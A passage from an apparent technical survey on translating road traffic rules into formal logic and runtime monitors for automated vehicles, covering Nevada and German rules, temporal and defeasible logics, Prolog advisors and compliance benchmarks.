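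A car that is choosing what to do also has to predict where B will go, since their paths may cross only if B turns. There is no standard way to make such predictions, and many companies keep their methods secret. Two monitors with the same definition of yielding could therefore reach different results because they predict different paths. After the event, no prediction is needed because the recording shows where B went. A regulator who reviews recordings can use a simpler rule than the car could, but might then blame the car for failing to predict a turn that B never signalled.

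Nevada law also uses safety as a test of legality. In some situations, a driver has to yield until they can proceed "with reasonable safety". This phrase doesn't specify distances or times, so a developer has to bring in a standard from elsewhere, such as research on how close vehicles come to colliding. That standard then largely determines whether a manoeuvre counts as legal, although no legislature has voted on it.

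### Turn signals and the 300-foot problem

The turn-signal rule requires 100 feet of signalling, which causes trouble on a short street, and 300 feet outside business and residential districts. Even with these distances specified, the rule is hard to code, partly because "turn" needs a definition. The rule covers any turn "from a direct course", which read literally would include following a bend in the road or swerving round a pothole. To exclude these, a program has to compare the car's path with the direction of the road. It also needs a point where the turn begins, such as a lane marking.

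The monitor also needs a map that shows where business and residential districts start and end, and a record of recent driving. At 45 miles an hour, a vehicle travels 300 feet in about four and a half seconds, so a monitor that keeps only the last three seconds of driving can't confirm that the signal was on for long enough. If the vehicle's route changes to include a turn when the side street is 150 feet away, the vehicle can no longer comply, and a monitor that had reported no problem until then would detect the violation only in hindsight.

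The 300-foot minimum can also clash with another Nevada rule, which covers centre turn lanes, the lanes that drivers in both directions use for turning left. A driver may travel no more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before turning. Outside a business or residential district, a driver must signal for 300 feet before turning left, but can spend only 200 of them in the turn lane.

Whether this is a real conflict depends on how one counts the signalling distance, and the wording allows two ways. A human driver puts on the left indicator, moves into the centre lane, leaves the indicator on and turns. Counted as one manoeuvre, the signal has been on for well over 300 feet and the driver has broken no rule. But a programmer might treat entering the lane and turning out of it as two manoeuvres, each with its own signal. The count for the turn then starts at zero when the car enters the lane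 and can never exceed 200 feet, so the program would find every such turn unlawful. As *Le Nozze di Giustizia* argues from European examples, rules with numbers are especially prone to absurd results like this, and some could go unnoticed even if legislators wrote the rules in code.

The experiment had only two teams and two rules, too few to estimate how often formal versions of a law will differ. The teams warned that their readings might not be representative, so they listed the points where interpretations can diverge instead of comparing their formulas line by line. They didn't run both versions on the same recorded drives, which would have shown how many verdicts differed.

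### The speed-limit experiment in more detail

The experiment by Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti did compare verdicts, and with many more people. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the setup. The 52 programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They received the speed record from a commuter's Toyota Prius and a file of realistic speed limits that the researchers had compiled by hand, and had two weeks to write their programs.

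The students worked in three groups, each with different instructions. One group had to implement "the letter of the law", and another apparently had to implement its intent. The third had a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and the researchers also explained it in person.

Reasonable programs can issue very different numbers of speeding tickets for the same recorded speeds and limits. Suppose a car on a commute exceeds the limit by 3 miles an hour on three hills, for 40 seconds each time, and the sensor takes a reading every second. A program that issues a ticket for every reading above the limit produces 120 tickets. One that treats each unbroken stretch as a single offence produces three. One that allows a tolerance of 5 miles an hour, as many police officers do, produces none.

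The most interesting comparison is between the students who had the specification and those who didn't. If a good specification removed most of the variation, a road authority could solve much of the problem by writing one. The accounts by Ars Technica, Robohub and the Oxford Uehiro Centre give the overall range of results but don't break it down by group. Some students in the letter-of-the-law group noticed that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would. The researchers concluded that results can vary widely unless the responsible authority takes precautions, such as drafting a specification and testing the software rigorously. They have strong evidence for the variation, but it is less clear how much the precautions help.

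The tolerance also complicates congruence. A program that ignores an excess of 3 miles an hour matches what the police do but not the statute. Enforcement equipment often has such allowances built in. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) notes that red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers up to 2.8 metres. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of baseball's automated system for calling balls and strikes, likewise found a deliberate gap between a clear rule and the way the technology enforces it.

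Anyone measuring whether a monitor agrees with "the law" must first decide whether it should match the legal text or enforcement practice. Police officers can adjust their tolerance to the circumstances, such as by being stricter outside a school. Hartzog and colleagues point out that programmers have to make all such decisions in advance, so a program can adjust its tolerance only for circumstances they foresaw. A monitor can report exactly how far a vehicle exceeds the limit and leave the tolerance as a separate setting that an authority can see and change. Hiding the tolerance in the definition of "speed" or "limit" would be a mistake, because nobody would look for it there.

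### How much agreement to expect

Researchers have found similar disagreement in other areas of law. In one case study, participants spent 50 minutes looking for ambiguities in 104 lines of legal text, using a list of ambiguity types. They found 33 on average, but didn't agree closely on how many there were or which type each belonged to. In another study, graduate students of software engineering judged whether the requirements for a health records system met American privacy regulations. After comparing the students' answers with those of experts, the researchers concluded that the average student was ill-prepared to write legally compliant software and that experts were essential.

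Inexperience may explain part of the West Point results too, but the Nevada companies specialised in this work and still disagreed. Speed limits and signalling distances are about as concrete as road law gets, so they would seem to meet some scholars' recommendation to automate only clear and concrete laws. The disagreements about them came less from vague words than from questions that the legislature never considered, such as when one offence ends and the next begins, or whether one signal can serve two manoeuvres.

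Questions like these are in some ways easier to deal with than open texture. They usually have several acceptable answers, and once somebody with authority picks one, everybody can adopt it. Fixing a number for a word like "reasonable", by contrast, changes the law.

The remaining disagreement does little harm when each company uses its formal rules only to design its own car, but a regulator can't compare violation rates from two companies that count violations differently. If Motional and Kontrol had each scored their own fleet, the company with the broader rules could have reported more violations even if its cars drove better.

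The German team's paired definitions suggest a way to compare such versions. Two teams could run their monitors on the same recorded drives and set aside every case that either monitor leaves undecided. The monitors contradict each other only where one classifies the car as certainly keeping the rule and the other as certainly breaking it. There would probably be few enough of these cases for lawyers to review each one.

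## Logics for time, duties and exceptions

Once every term in a rule has a definition, somebody still has to join the terms. A plain "if, then" is enough for a speed limit but not for a stop sign. A car crossing the line at walking pace may have stopped properly a moment earlier or may have rolled through, and its speed at that instant isn't enough to tell which. A plain "if, then" also can't distinguish what a driver does from what a driver must do, or "must" from "may". Most road rules also have exceptions, often in a different part of the traffic code.

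Engineers at first planned a vehicle's movements without formal logic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) describes how they treated a red light as an obstacle in space and time, blocking the lane until the light changes. This works for fixed rules such as speed limits but not for rules on how road users behave towards one another. For those, Esterle and colleagues want a logical language expressive enough to state the law, with a mechanical way of checking behaviour against it. These aims conflict because checking tends to get harder as a language becomes more expressive.

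### A stop sign in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds words for time to ordinary logic. Its basic version, linear temporal logic (LTL), treats a drive as a row of snapshots and has operators such as "always", "next" and "until". Metric temporal logic adds durations, such as "always for the next three seconds". Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, used the metric version for German junctions. With shorter names, their stop-sign rule is

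```
G( passes_line ∧ stop_sign ∧ ¬traffic_light
      →  O( G[0,3]( at_line ∧ still ) ) )
```

`G` means "always", `O` means "at least once up to now", and `G[0,3]` means "at every moment from now until three seconds later". The signs ∧, ¬ and → mean "and", "not" and "if, then". The formula means that at every moment of the drive, if the car is passing the line at a stop sign and no traffic light is working there, then it has already stood still, less than one metre behind the line, for three seconds. "Still" means no faster than 0.1 metres per second.

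The table shows two invented cars at one-second intervals. A negative distance means the front of the car is past the line.

| Time | Car A: distance to line | Car A: speed | Car B: distance to line | Car B: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.5 m | 4 m/s | 4.5 m | 4 m/s |
| 1 s | 1.5 m | 2 m/s | 1.5 m | 2 m/s |
| 2 s | 0.5 m | 0 m/s | 0.5 m | 0 m/s |
| 3 s | 0.5 m | 0 m/s | 0.5 m | 0 m/s |
| 4 s | 0.5 m | 0 m/s | 0.5 m | 0 m/s |
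| 5 s | 0.5 m | 0 m/s | −0.5 m | 2 m/s |
| 6 s | −0.5 m | 2 m/s | −3.5 m | 4 m/s |

Car A passes the line at 5 seconds, the last snapshot with the line still ahead. The program looks back and finds that A stood behind the line from 2 to 5 seconds, so A kept the rule. Car B passes at 4 seconds after standing for only two seconds, so it broke the rule. Without the durations, the formula would only check whether the car had ever stood behind the line, and both cars would comply. A programmer can imitate a duration in LTL by chaining "next" operators, but at 25 snapshots a second, three seconds takes 75 of them.

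The researchers chose the figure of three seconds. The German stop sign requires drivers to stop and give way but sets no duration. In recordings from two junctions, about 90% of vehicles complied with the rule, but this figure includes vehicles that never passed a stop sign and so complied automatically. These were the majority, so at least about a fifth of the vehicles that did pass a stop sign must have failed. Many drivers rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just after it.

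The formula suits short recordings better than whole journeys. "At least once up to now" has no time limit, and `at_line` is true at any stop line, so a car that waited properly at its first stop sign would satisfy the condition at every later one. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each scenario contains a single junction. The formula can also miss a violation, because it registers a crossing only if a snapshot shows the car in the last metre before the line. At ten snapshots a second, a car doing 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres between snapshots, so it can pass through that metre unrecorded and count as compliant.

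Rule 171 of Britain's Highway Code also tells drivers to wait for a safe gap in the traffic. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) gives an LTL version built on "until". In words, if there is a stop sign, the car stops until there is a safe gap, and the gap lasts until the car enters the junction. But in LTL, "P until Q" is true if Q is true at the start. A car that finds a safe gap on arrival therefore never has to stop, even though stopping is the only thing the rule makes compulsory. The formula needs a separate condition that the car stood still at least once.

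LTL also treats "safe gap" as a bare label that is either true or false. Schwammberger and Alves therefore extend a spatial logic, whose formulas can describe what lies next to what, such as the car's own stretch of lane followed by free road and then the junction. Their road model has no pavements, so it can't represent a pedestrian walking towards the kerb. Instead, the model adds a kind of virtual crossing that spans the whole road whenever somebody wants to cross.

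### German rules on overtaking and motorways

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, took on the German overtaking paragraph. They divide the work into codification, which puts the sentence into logic, and concretisation, which defines terms such as "overtaking" by positions and speeds. They mark four instants: the car touches the lane divider, is fully in the left lane, touches the divider again, and is fully back. Their three formulas are, in slightly plainer names,

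```
G( begins_overtaking   →  safe_gap_behind )
G( starts_to_return    ↔  safe_to_return )
G( finishes_overtaking →  safe_gap_behind )
```

The law forbids endangering drivers who approach from behind in the left lane. German courts accept that these drivers may have to slow down if they can do so safely, so Rizaldi and colleagues interpret "endangered" as a lack of safe distance. The middle rule covers the duty to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". Its double arrow means "if and only if", so the car starts to return exactly when returning is safe.

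Rizaldi and colleagues tested the formulas on a simulated car that overtook another travelling at 40 km/h. The car kept the first and last rules but broke the middle one. Almost any car would break it, because starting to return happens at a single instant, while the gap normally stays large enough afterwards. The run passed once they weakened the double arrow ("if and only if") to "if the car starts to return, it is safe". But a car that never leaves the left lane also passes that version, so the rule no longer requires returning "as soon as possible". A timed rule, such as returning within five seconds of a safe gap opening, would restore that requirement, though someone would have to justify the choice of five seconds. Rizaldi and colleagues point to logics with durations for writing such rules.

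They used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that their programs for detecting lanes and judging safe distance match the definitions, and then to generate the monitor's code. For the trial, they replaced exact real numbers with the rounded numbers computers normally use, which the proofs don't cover.

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) formalized nine motorway rules. They drew on the German road code, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers, and restated each rule in precise ordinary language that lawyers could check before it was turned into a formula. They then checked more than 2,500 recorded vehicles against the rules, each over several seconds.

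| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| No passing on the right, with exceptions | 99.2% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
| Speed limits | 77.9% |
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| All the tested rules together | 36.6% |

Strict settings don't explain the safe-distance figure, because with an assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds, two cars at 108 km/h need a gap of only about 11 metres. Rules on stopping, U-turns and emergency lanes scored 100%, but the situations they cover never arose, so these scores show only that the formulas raised no false alarms.

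The formulas include the exceptions to the rules. For example, the safe-distance rule contains the condition "nobody has cut in during the last three seconds", because a driver has three seconds to restore the safe distance after another car cuts in. The rule against driving faster than traffic to the left has three exceptions: queues and slow traffic (where the car on the right may be up to 20 km/h faster), lanes separated by a broad marking, and access ramps. One formula covers all three, but it is long, and anyone who adds a fourth exception has to edit it without disturbing the rest.

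### Duties, exceptions and the Queensland overtaking rule

Deontic logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions. "The car must stop" can be true while "the car stops" is false, and lawyers need to state both. They also need to state duties that arise when another duty is broken. For example, a driver must not hit a parked car, but one who does must stop and leave contact details. If a programmer writes the first duty as a fact, "no driver hits a parked car", a collision contradicts the program. Classical logic can prove anything from a contradiction, including that the driver may leave.

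Defeasible logic deals with exceptions. Its rules lead to conclusions that hold unless a stronger rule defeats them. Defeasible deontic logic combines the two, and researchers in Queensland applied it to the state's overtaking rules. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022) note that the exceptions in these rules, and not only the vague expressions, are a problem for an automated vehicle. The general rule forbids drivers to overtake unless they have a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. A simplified encoding has a prohibition, an exception and a priority:

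```
r1:  a vehicle is ahead                 ⇒  overtaking is forbidden
r2:  the view is clear
     and overtaking is safe             ⇒  overtaking is permitted
r2 > r1
```

The double-shafted arrow marks a conclusion that another rule can defeat, and the last line makes r2 stronger than r1. To decide a case, the program collects the rules whose conditions hold. It accepts a conclusion if at least one of these rules supports it and a stronger rule defeats each rule against it. If the car's sensors can't confirm that the view is clear, r2 doesn't apply and overtaking stays forbidden, which is the sensible default.

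Now suppose a police officer signals drivers to stay in line. The programmer adds a rule r3, which forbids overtaking when an officer gives this signal, and the priority r3 > r2.

| Clear view | Safe to overtake | Officer's signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | forbidden by r1 |
| yes | yes | no | permitted, since r2 defeats r1 |
| yes | yes | yes | forbidden, since r3 defeats r2 |

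Rules r1 and r2 did not have to change. But if the programmer forgets the new priority, r2 and r3 block each other and the program reaches no conclusion in the last case. The car then needs some other way to decide. A missing priority is at least easy to search for, unlike an exception omitted from a long temporal formula, where nothing shows that it is missing.

The method in *Traffic rule formalization for autonomous vehicle* sorts provisions into obligations, prohibitions and permissions before encoding them. *Traffic rules compliance checking of automated vehicle maneuvers*, from the same group, reports 40 experiments on eight realistic scenarios and calls the framework promising. The experiments cover one family of rules, so they provide little evidence of how the method would handle a whole road code. The logic also cannot determine whether a view is clear, which still requires a definition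 of "clear" and the car's sensors.

Choosing defeasible deontic logic leaves some legal questions open. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins ask whether conflicting norms should ever produce a permission. For example, may a driver turn left if one sign orders it, another forbids it, and neither has priority? They also ask whether a duty extends to everything that follows from it. Whoever builds the reasoning software makes these legal choices for everyone who uses it.

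Basic defeasible rules do not represent time. Chan, Li and colleagues add it in *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*. Their logic also lets the person in charge of an event differ from whoever carries it out. A rule could then make one person responsible for a child's seat belt even if the child unfastens it. This distinction matters more in a vehicle without a driver, where the company, a remote assistant and a passenger may each have duties.

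### The Highway Code as an advice program

Logic programming is a more practical approach, in which the programmer writes rules that a general-purpose interpreter can run. The usual language is Prolog, which was also used for the British Nationality Act program. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, used logic programming for RoTRA, the Rules of the Road Advisor. They went through all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand and left out those that make no sense for an automated car, such as the rule against tinted glasses in poor visibility. The result was 313 Prolog rules, because some provisions needed several.

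Rule 226 requires headlights when visibility is seriously reduced and allows fog lights. Part of it becomes

```
rule(r226a, standard, [visibilitySeriouslyReduced], [],
     [must-headlights_on, should-fog_lights_on]).
```

The entries are the rule's name, its context (ordinary driving or an emergency), the facts that must hold, the car's intentions (none here), and the resulting advice. "Must" marks a legal requirement and "should" a recommendation. The car sends RoTRA its context, facts and intentions. RoTRA returns the advice from every rule whose conditions all appear in what the car sent, but the car still decides what to do.

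This matching is simple and fast. A query about a car approaching a red light took about a millisecond on a 2020 desktop computer. But the matching cannot express "unless", so the programmer has to turn each exception into a fact the car can report. A companion rule, for instance, requires fog lights to be off when visibility is clear. In a light mist, when visibility is neither clear nor seriously reduced, neither rule applies, although the Highway Code forbids fog lights then. The rules cover this case only if everybody defines "clear" as "not seriously reduced".

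Collenette and colleagues also found an unwritten order of priority in the Highway Code, in which a police officer's directions override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. RoTRA doesn't include this order or check its advice for conflicts. They suggest that a car can prefer a "must" to a "should" and choose freely between two "shoulds". This doesn't resolve conflicts between two "musts", such as when an officer waves a car through a red light.

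To see how much the recommendations matter, Collenette and colleagues simulated two cars, both designed to finish quickly. One followed all of RoTRA's advice. The other, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "musts". It obeyed traffic lights, but stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car and turned right across the path of oncoming traffic. They would fail it in a driving test, yet they describe its driving as, strictly speaking, legal. That is doubtful, because consideration for others is itself one of RoTRA's "musts", and turning across oncoming traffic shows little of it. The software had no way to measure consideration. A car can't ignore every "should" and still obey an open-textured "must", because the recommendations are often the best available account of what the "must" requires.

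### Readable rules, violation detectors and a validator

RoTRA's rules are short, but a lawyer would need help to read them. Swansea University researchers instead wrote the junction rules in Logical English, the controlled natural language that software translates into Prolog. Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, use it for Rules 170 and 171. A stop-sign rule in the same style could be

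```
a vehicle must stop at the line of a junction
if the vehicle approaches the junction
and the junction has a stop sign
and it is not the case that
    an exception applies to the vehicle.
```

and its Prolog translation would look roughly like this:

```
must_stop(Vehicle, Junction) :-
    approaches(Vehicle, Junction),
    has_stop_sign(Junction),
    \+ exception(Vehicle).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `\+` means "the program can't prove that". A separate rule can then grant an exception to emergency vehicles. An exception applies only if the program can prove it, so a car with no information about exceptions must stop. The same convention is riskier when it counts against the driver. In the system that Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2024) describe in *Mind the Gaps*, a vehicle potentially violates the rule on entering a junction if it has a red light and the program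 can't prove that it has stopped. The program would therefore report a stationary car if the camera failed to record its speed.

Readable rules can still be ambiguous. In Sartor and Wyner's version of Rule 170, a vehicle should give way if it is at a junction and a pedestrian is crossing or waiting to cross. An English reader could take "at a junction" to apply only to the crossing pedestrian. The brackets in the generated Prolog apply it to both, so a lawyer needs to check the brackets too. Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, take a similar approach with a template of "IF", "you MUST" and an optional "UNLESS". Their format also permits duties to "be aware that" something is the case, which they admit nobody can verify from the outside.

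The Swansea systems divide enforcement among separate programs, much as it is divided between cameras and courts. Detectors observe only outward behaviour, such as a car's position and speed, and record potential violations. A validator receives the detector's record and the vehicle's account of its surroundings and reasons. It applies the same traffic rules and classifies the violation as punishable or mitigated. If an ordinary car and an ambulance both run a red light, the detector reports both, and the validator classifies the ambulance's violation as mitigated. This division is sound because a detector can't observe why somebody crossed the line, and the rules it runs can stay simple.

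The 2025 framework goes further by letting the vehicle supply its own reasons. As written, one of its exceptions accepts any justification, so "the passenger is late" would lift the duty to stop as effectively as "a patient is dying", and the validator would have to reject bad excuses afterwards. Sartor and Wyner describe this part as a proof of concept and work in progress. They also give each vehicle a stock of penalty points and let it break a rule if it has enough points left to cover the penalty, though it becomes less willing to do so as the points run out. This may be a fair model of some human drivers, but it is hard to defend as a design for a fleet because it lets vehicles use up points to avoid legal duties.

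### Comparing the three families

| | Temporal logic | Defeasible deontic logic | Logic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses best | order and duration of events | duties, permissions and conflicts | chains of definitions and conditions |
| Readability | hard without training | short rules, but the reader must trace priorities | good in Logical English, fair in Prolog |
| Speed of checking | fast on a recorded drive, slow for all possible drives | fast for simple rules | usually fast, but may never finish |
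| Exceptions | inside each formula | separate rules with priorities | "not the case that" conditions |

The projects used different rules, so their results can't show which logic would work best on the same rule. Temporal logic seems the better choice for counting violations in recorded driving, because the evidence is a series of positions and speeds and many disputes concern timing. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) explain in their survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, that a version called signal temporal logic can also measure the degree of compliance. For example, a car doing 53 km/h under a 50 km/h limit might score −3, and one doing 45 km/h would score 5. Defeasible rules are easier to maintain for working out which duty applied, because they keep the layout of the statute, with the exception next to the rule.

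A developer can combine these logics. Chan and colleagues add time to defeasible rules, and *Towards Metric Temporal Answer Set Programming* (2020) adds it to answer set programming, a relative of Prolog. Its traffic-light example combines a default rule with a rule about when an event starts and how long it lasts. In a looser arrangement, defeasible rules could select the duty and a temporal monitor could then check whether the car fulfilled it. This keeps each part simple, but someone has to make sure that "junction" and "stop" have the same meaning in both.

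### Why more expressive logics are harder to check

A program can easily check one recorded drive, even against a long formula, because it only has to work through the snapshots. Proving that a car will comply on every possible drive is much harder. If a rule depends on ten yes-or-no facts over 20 snapshots, one recording fills 200 entries in a table. The ten facts can combine in 1,024 ways at each snapshot, so the number of possible drives has 61 digits. Proof tools avoid listing them all by working out which combinations can follow which, but each additional fact still doubles the number of combinations.

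Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger showed in the early 1990s that if time is continuous and formulas in metric temporal logic can demand exact delays, no program can determine, for every formula, whether any sequence of events would satisfy it. Drafters who write rules in this logic therefore have no general way to check whether anyone could obey them. Dividing time into snapshots, as Maierhofer and colleagues do, makes the question answerable, though the answer can still take impractically long to compute.

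Higher-order logic, the language Isabelle uses, can define almost anything in mathematics, but no program can settle every question in it, so people have to guide the proofs. Rizaldi and colleagues therefore use it only for definitions such as safe distance, and write the traffic rules in LTL, which a computer can check automatically.

Prolog can get stuck in a loop on a simple rule. In Germany, a driver at a junction without signs or lights gives way to traffic from the right. A programmer might write this as "a car may go if the car on its right may not". Suppose four cars, A to D, arrive together from four directions, each with the next one on its right. To find out whether A may go, the program checks B, then C, then D, then A again, and repeats this until it runs out of memory. An answer set solver would stop and return two solutions: A and C go, or B and D go. Neither the program nor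 the rule gives a reason to prefer one, and human drivers usually solve the problem by waving somebody through.

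## Checking a moving vehicle and ranking its duties

To apply a formal road rule to a real car, software needs a description of the surrounding traffic, which other software builds from sensor data and a map. For example, a car that moves left on a motorway in front of a faster one may break Chinese law, which allows a lane change only if it doesn't impede vehicles in the lane the driver is entering.

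| Step | Lane-change example |
|---|---|
| Sensors and map | Radar, cameras and a map of the lane markings |
| Scene | The car is doing 25 m/s and overlaps the left lane line. Another car, 25 m behind in the left lane, is doing 30 m/s. |
| Applicable rule | A lane change must not impede vehicles in the new lane. |
| Verdict | At these speeds the gap must exceed 30.6 m, so the car has broken the rule. |
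| Response | The software records the violation, warns the driving system or chooses another path. |

The law doesn't give the figure of 30.6 m. It follows from a formula that Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, fitted to recordings of Chinese drivers. Unless the speeds differ greatly, the formula is

```
minimum gap (m) = 13.6 + 3.4 × (rear car's speed − own speed, in m/s)
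```

Yu and colleagues give each rule a trigger that determines when it applies. The lane-change rule applies when the car's outline touches a lane line while the car is moving sideways. Overtaking contains two lane changes, each with a stretch on the lane line, so the program evaluates their triggers' common parts only once. An incorrect trigger produces an incorrect verdict even if the rest of the rule is correct, for example by applying a ban on left turns to a car that turned outside the area of the ban.

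### Recorded drives, live monitoring and planned paths

A developer can run the same check on a recording, on a car as it drives, or on a path the car hasn't driven yet. The available information differs among the three cases, even if the rule is the same.

A program checking a recorded drive can also use data on what happened next. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes such a check on simulated drives by Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. It compares the controller's behaviour with a formal model rather than with traffic law, but the practical difficulty of getting the data is the same. The researchers had to modify Autoware first because it didn't expose one of the speeds the check needed. Their script is fast enough to run live, but they leave using it to intervene in the driving to later work.

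A live monitor has only past and present data. It can use this data to warn the driving software or store evidence for a regulator. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports field tests of one such monitor that combined virtual traffic with real roads. The monitor detected that more than half of the 20 automated driving systems tested failed to yield properly to road users with priority.

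The third use is to constrain what the car does. Manas and colleagues describe systems that test a planned path against formal rules and reject it if it would break one. Others remove options earlier, for example by dropping overtaking from the possible manoeuvres in a no-passing zone. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) takes a similar approach to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The software limits which of five actions, from accelerating to stopping, the controller may take, depending on speed and distance.

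The best recent evidence that such constraints work comes from simulation. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 planners, the programs that choose a car's path, in 5,800 scenes covering 34 traffic signs. The scenes were designed to encourage violations, for instance by making the forbidden road the shortest route. Standard planners both obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. The standard planner that reached its destination most often had the lowest score.

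The researchers then added explicit constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line, without changing the planners. The worst performer rose from 2.9% to 80.0%. The comparison favors the constrained planners, because they were given the applicable rule and the standard ones had no explicit access to the rules. It still shows that good general driving doesn't make a planner comply with a sign it has no information about.

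Smirnova and colleagues also trained a planner on successful drives by the constrained versions. It disobeyed the sign in only 3.4% of scenes, but in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign but never arrived. A regulator who counted only violations would miss that problem. The tests left out errors in recognising signs. Each scene centred on one rule, so the tests give little evidence about conflicts between rules.

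### Verdicts that have to wait

A live monitor sometimes can't determine whether a car is complying. Chinese law forbids driving on the line between lanes, but every lane change crosses one, so Yu and colleagues allow six seconds on the line. If a car touches the line 30 seconds into a drive, the monitor can't report a violation until 36 seconds. Until then, the car may be changing lanes normally or straddling two lanes, and the only accurate verdict is "undecided".

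The form of a rule determines when a monitor can reach a verdict. A monitor can detect a breach of "always keep 50 metres behind" at once, but it can't confirm compliance until the drive ends. For "return to the right lane after overtaking", it can confirm compliance as soon as the car returns, but without a deadline it can never report a breach, because the car might still return later.

Unclear intentions also delay a monitor's verdict. A car that moves into the right lane may be changing lanes, which is lawful, or starting to overtake on the right, which is not. *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same project, distinguishes three kinds of live monitor by how they handle this. The first uses only observed facts, so it has to wait. The second reads the car's own decision, so it can detect a planned overtake immediately. The third also predicts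 what other road users will do, which gives the earliest warning but makes the verdict depend on how accurate the predictions are.

The 2022 version read the car's decisions, while the 2024 version uses only facts. The change suits a regulator, who wants evidence of what a vehicle did. A planner benefits more from early warnings, even if some are wrong.

Smirnova and colleagues point out that if a car crashes halfway through a turn, nobody can determine whether it would have obeyed the sign. They count a test as a success only if the car obeys the sign and completes the route. That is a sensible way to score a planner, but a court could not treat an unfinished turn as illegal.

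### False verdicts from correct rules

In the lane-change example, the rear car was travelling at 30 m/s and the required gap was 30.6 m, but the actual gap was 25 m. If the sensors measure the rear car's speed as 28 m/s, the formula requires only 23.8 m and the check misses the violation. An error in the other direction could make the check flag a car that complied.

Small errors matter most near a threshold. Suppose the law requires a gap of 50 metres and a car holds a steady 50.5 metres, measured by a sensor that may be wrong by a metre. The readings will cross the limit repeatedly, and a program that counts every crossing will report violations even though the car committed none. With the paired definitions from the German highway project, the monitor can instead report a certain violation only below 49 metres and certain compliance only above 51, and leave the band between them undecided.

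A missed object or sign is worse, especially if the monitor and the planner use the same perception software. When Smirnova and colleagues hid the identity of the signs from their trained planner, its compliance in a sample of scenes fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. The benchmark still detected the violations because its checkers used the true signs. A monitor that relied on the planner's information about the signs would have missed them.

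Yu and colleagues call their monitor independent, and it does run separately, but it gets its data about the scene from the automated driving system it is supposed to check. This is a weakness in using on-board monitors for enforcement. A regulator would want to compare at least some of the monitor's results with roadside camera footage or manually checked recordings.

### An online monitor for Chinese roads

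Yu and colleagues found 25 articles on driving motor vehicles in a Chinese road-safety regulation, split them into 93 smaller rules and chose six representative articles for the monitor. Some of these articles contain numbers, such as the minimum following distance, but others use expressions like "not impede" and "not interfere", so the team had to find thresholds for them.

The team based these limits on two principles: a lawful manoeuvre should not lead to a crash, and it should not force another driver to brake noticeably or swerve. To find out when drivers brake or swerve, the team analysed traffic recordings from Chinese highways and intersections. The six-second limit for driving on a lane line, for example, covers 99% of the recorded lane changes.

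The other thresholds fit less well. By the team's definition of a violation, the minimum-gap formula wrongly flagged 160 of 767 lane changes and missed 8 violations. For left turns across oncoming traffic, the team required the two cars to reach the point where their paths cross at least 3.4 seconds apart. That threshold wrongly flagged 9 turns and missed 42 violations. These errors arose because drivers react differently to the same gap, not because sensors were faulty.

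Yu and colleagues say that avoiding false accusations is especially important for a monitor used in enforcement, which makes the 160 hard to accept. The thresholds also depend on the method. For the time to collision with the vehicle ahead at the start of a lane change, the 2022 version required 2.3 seconds and the 2024 version 1.8, although both used the same set of highway recordings. A car that started a lane change two seconds from collision would have violated only the 2022 version.

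The team then ran the monitor on the recorded vehicles.

| Rule | Vehicles checked | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 18,953 | 95.1% |
| Following distance | 18,261 | 84.5% |
| Lane changes | 3,729 | 19.3% |
| Driving on a lane line | 4,181 | 4.0% |
| Traffic lights | 12,994 | 9.9% |
| Left turns across oncoming traffic | 5,467 | 1.8% |

The first figure includes cars that were driving too slowly, so it doesn't mean that almost everyone was speeding. The speed rule sets a minimum of 100 km/h in the left lane of a highway with two lanes each way, and the recordings include congested traffic. One flagged car was doing 55.5 km/h, probably because traffic kept it from going faster. The monitor applied the article as the team had coded it and produced an absurd result, much as with the Nevada turn signals. In 2022 the team had suggested adding a module to cancel such violations when traffic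 conditions explain them.

For a field test, the researchers installed the monitor in a self-driving commercial vehicle and staged three violations on a test road. In one, the vehicle approached a slower vehicle, and the monitor reported a violation from when the gap fell to 50 metres until the test vehicle changed lanes about nine seconds later. Each check took about 1.3 milliseconds, so computing speed is not an obstacle for a rule set this size. Three staged violations are too few to show how often the monitor would be wrong in ordinary traffic.

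### Measuring how badly a car breaks a rule

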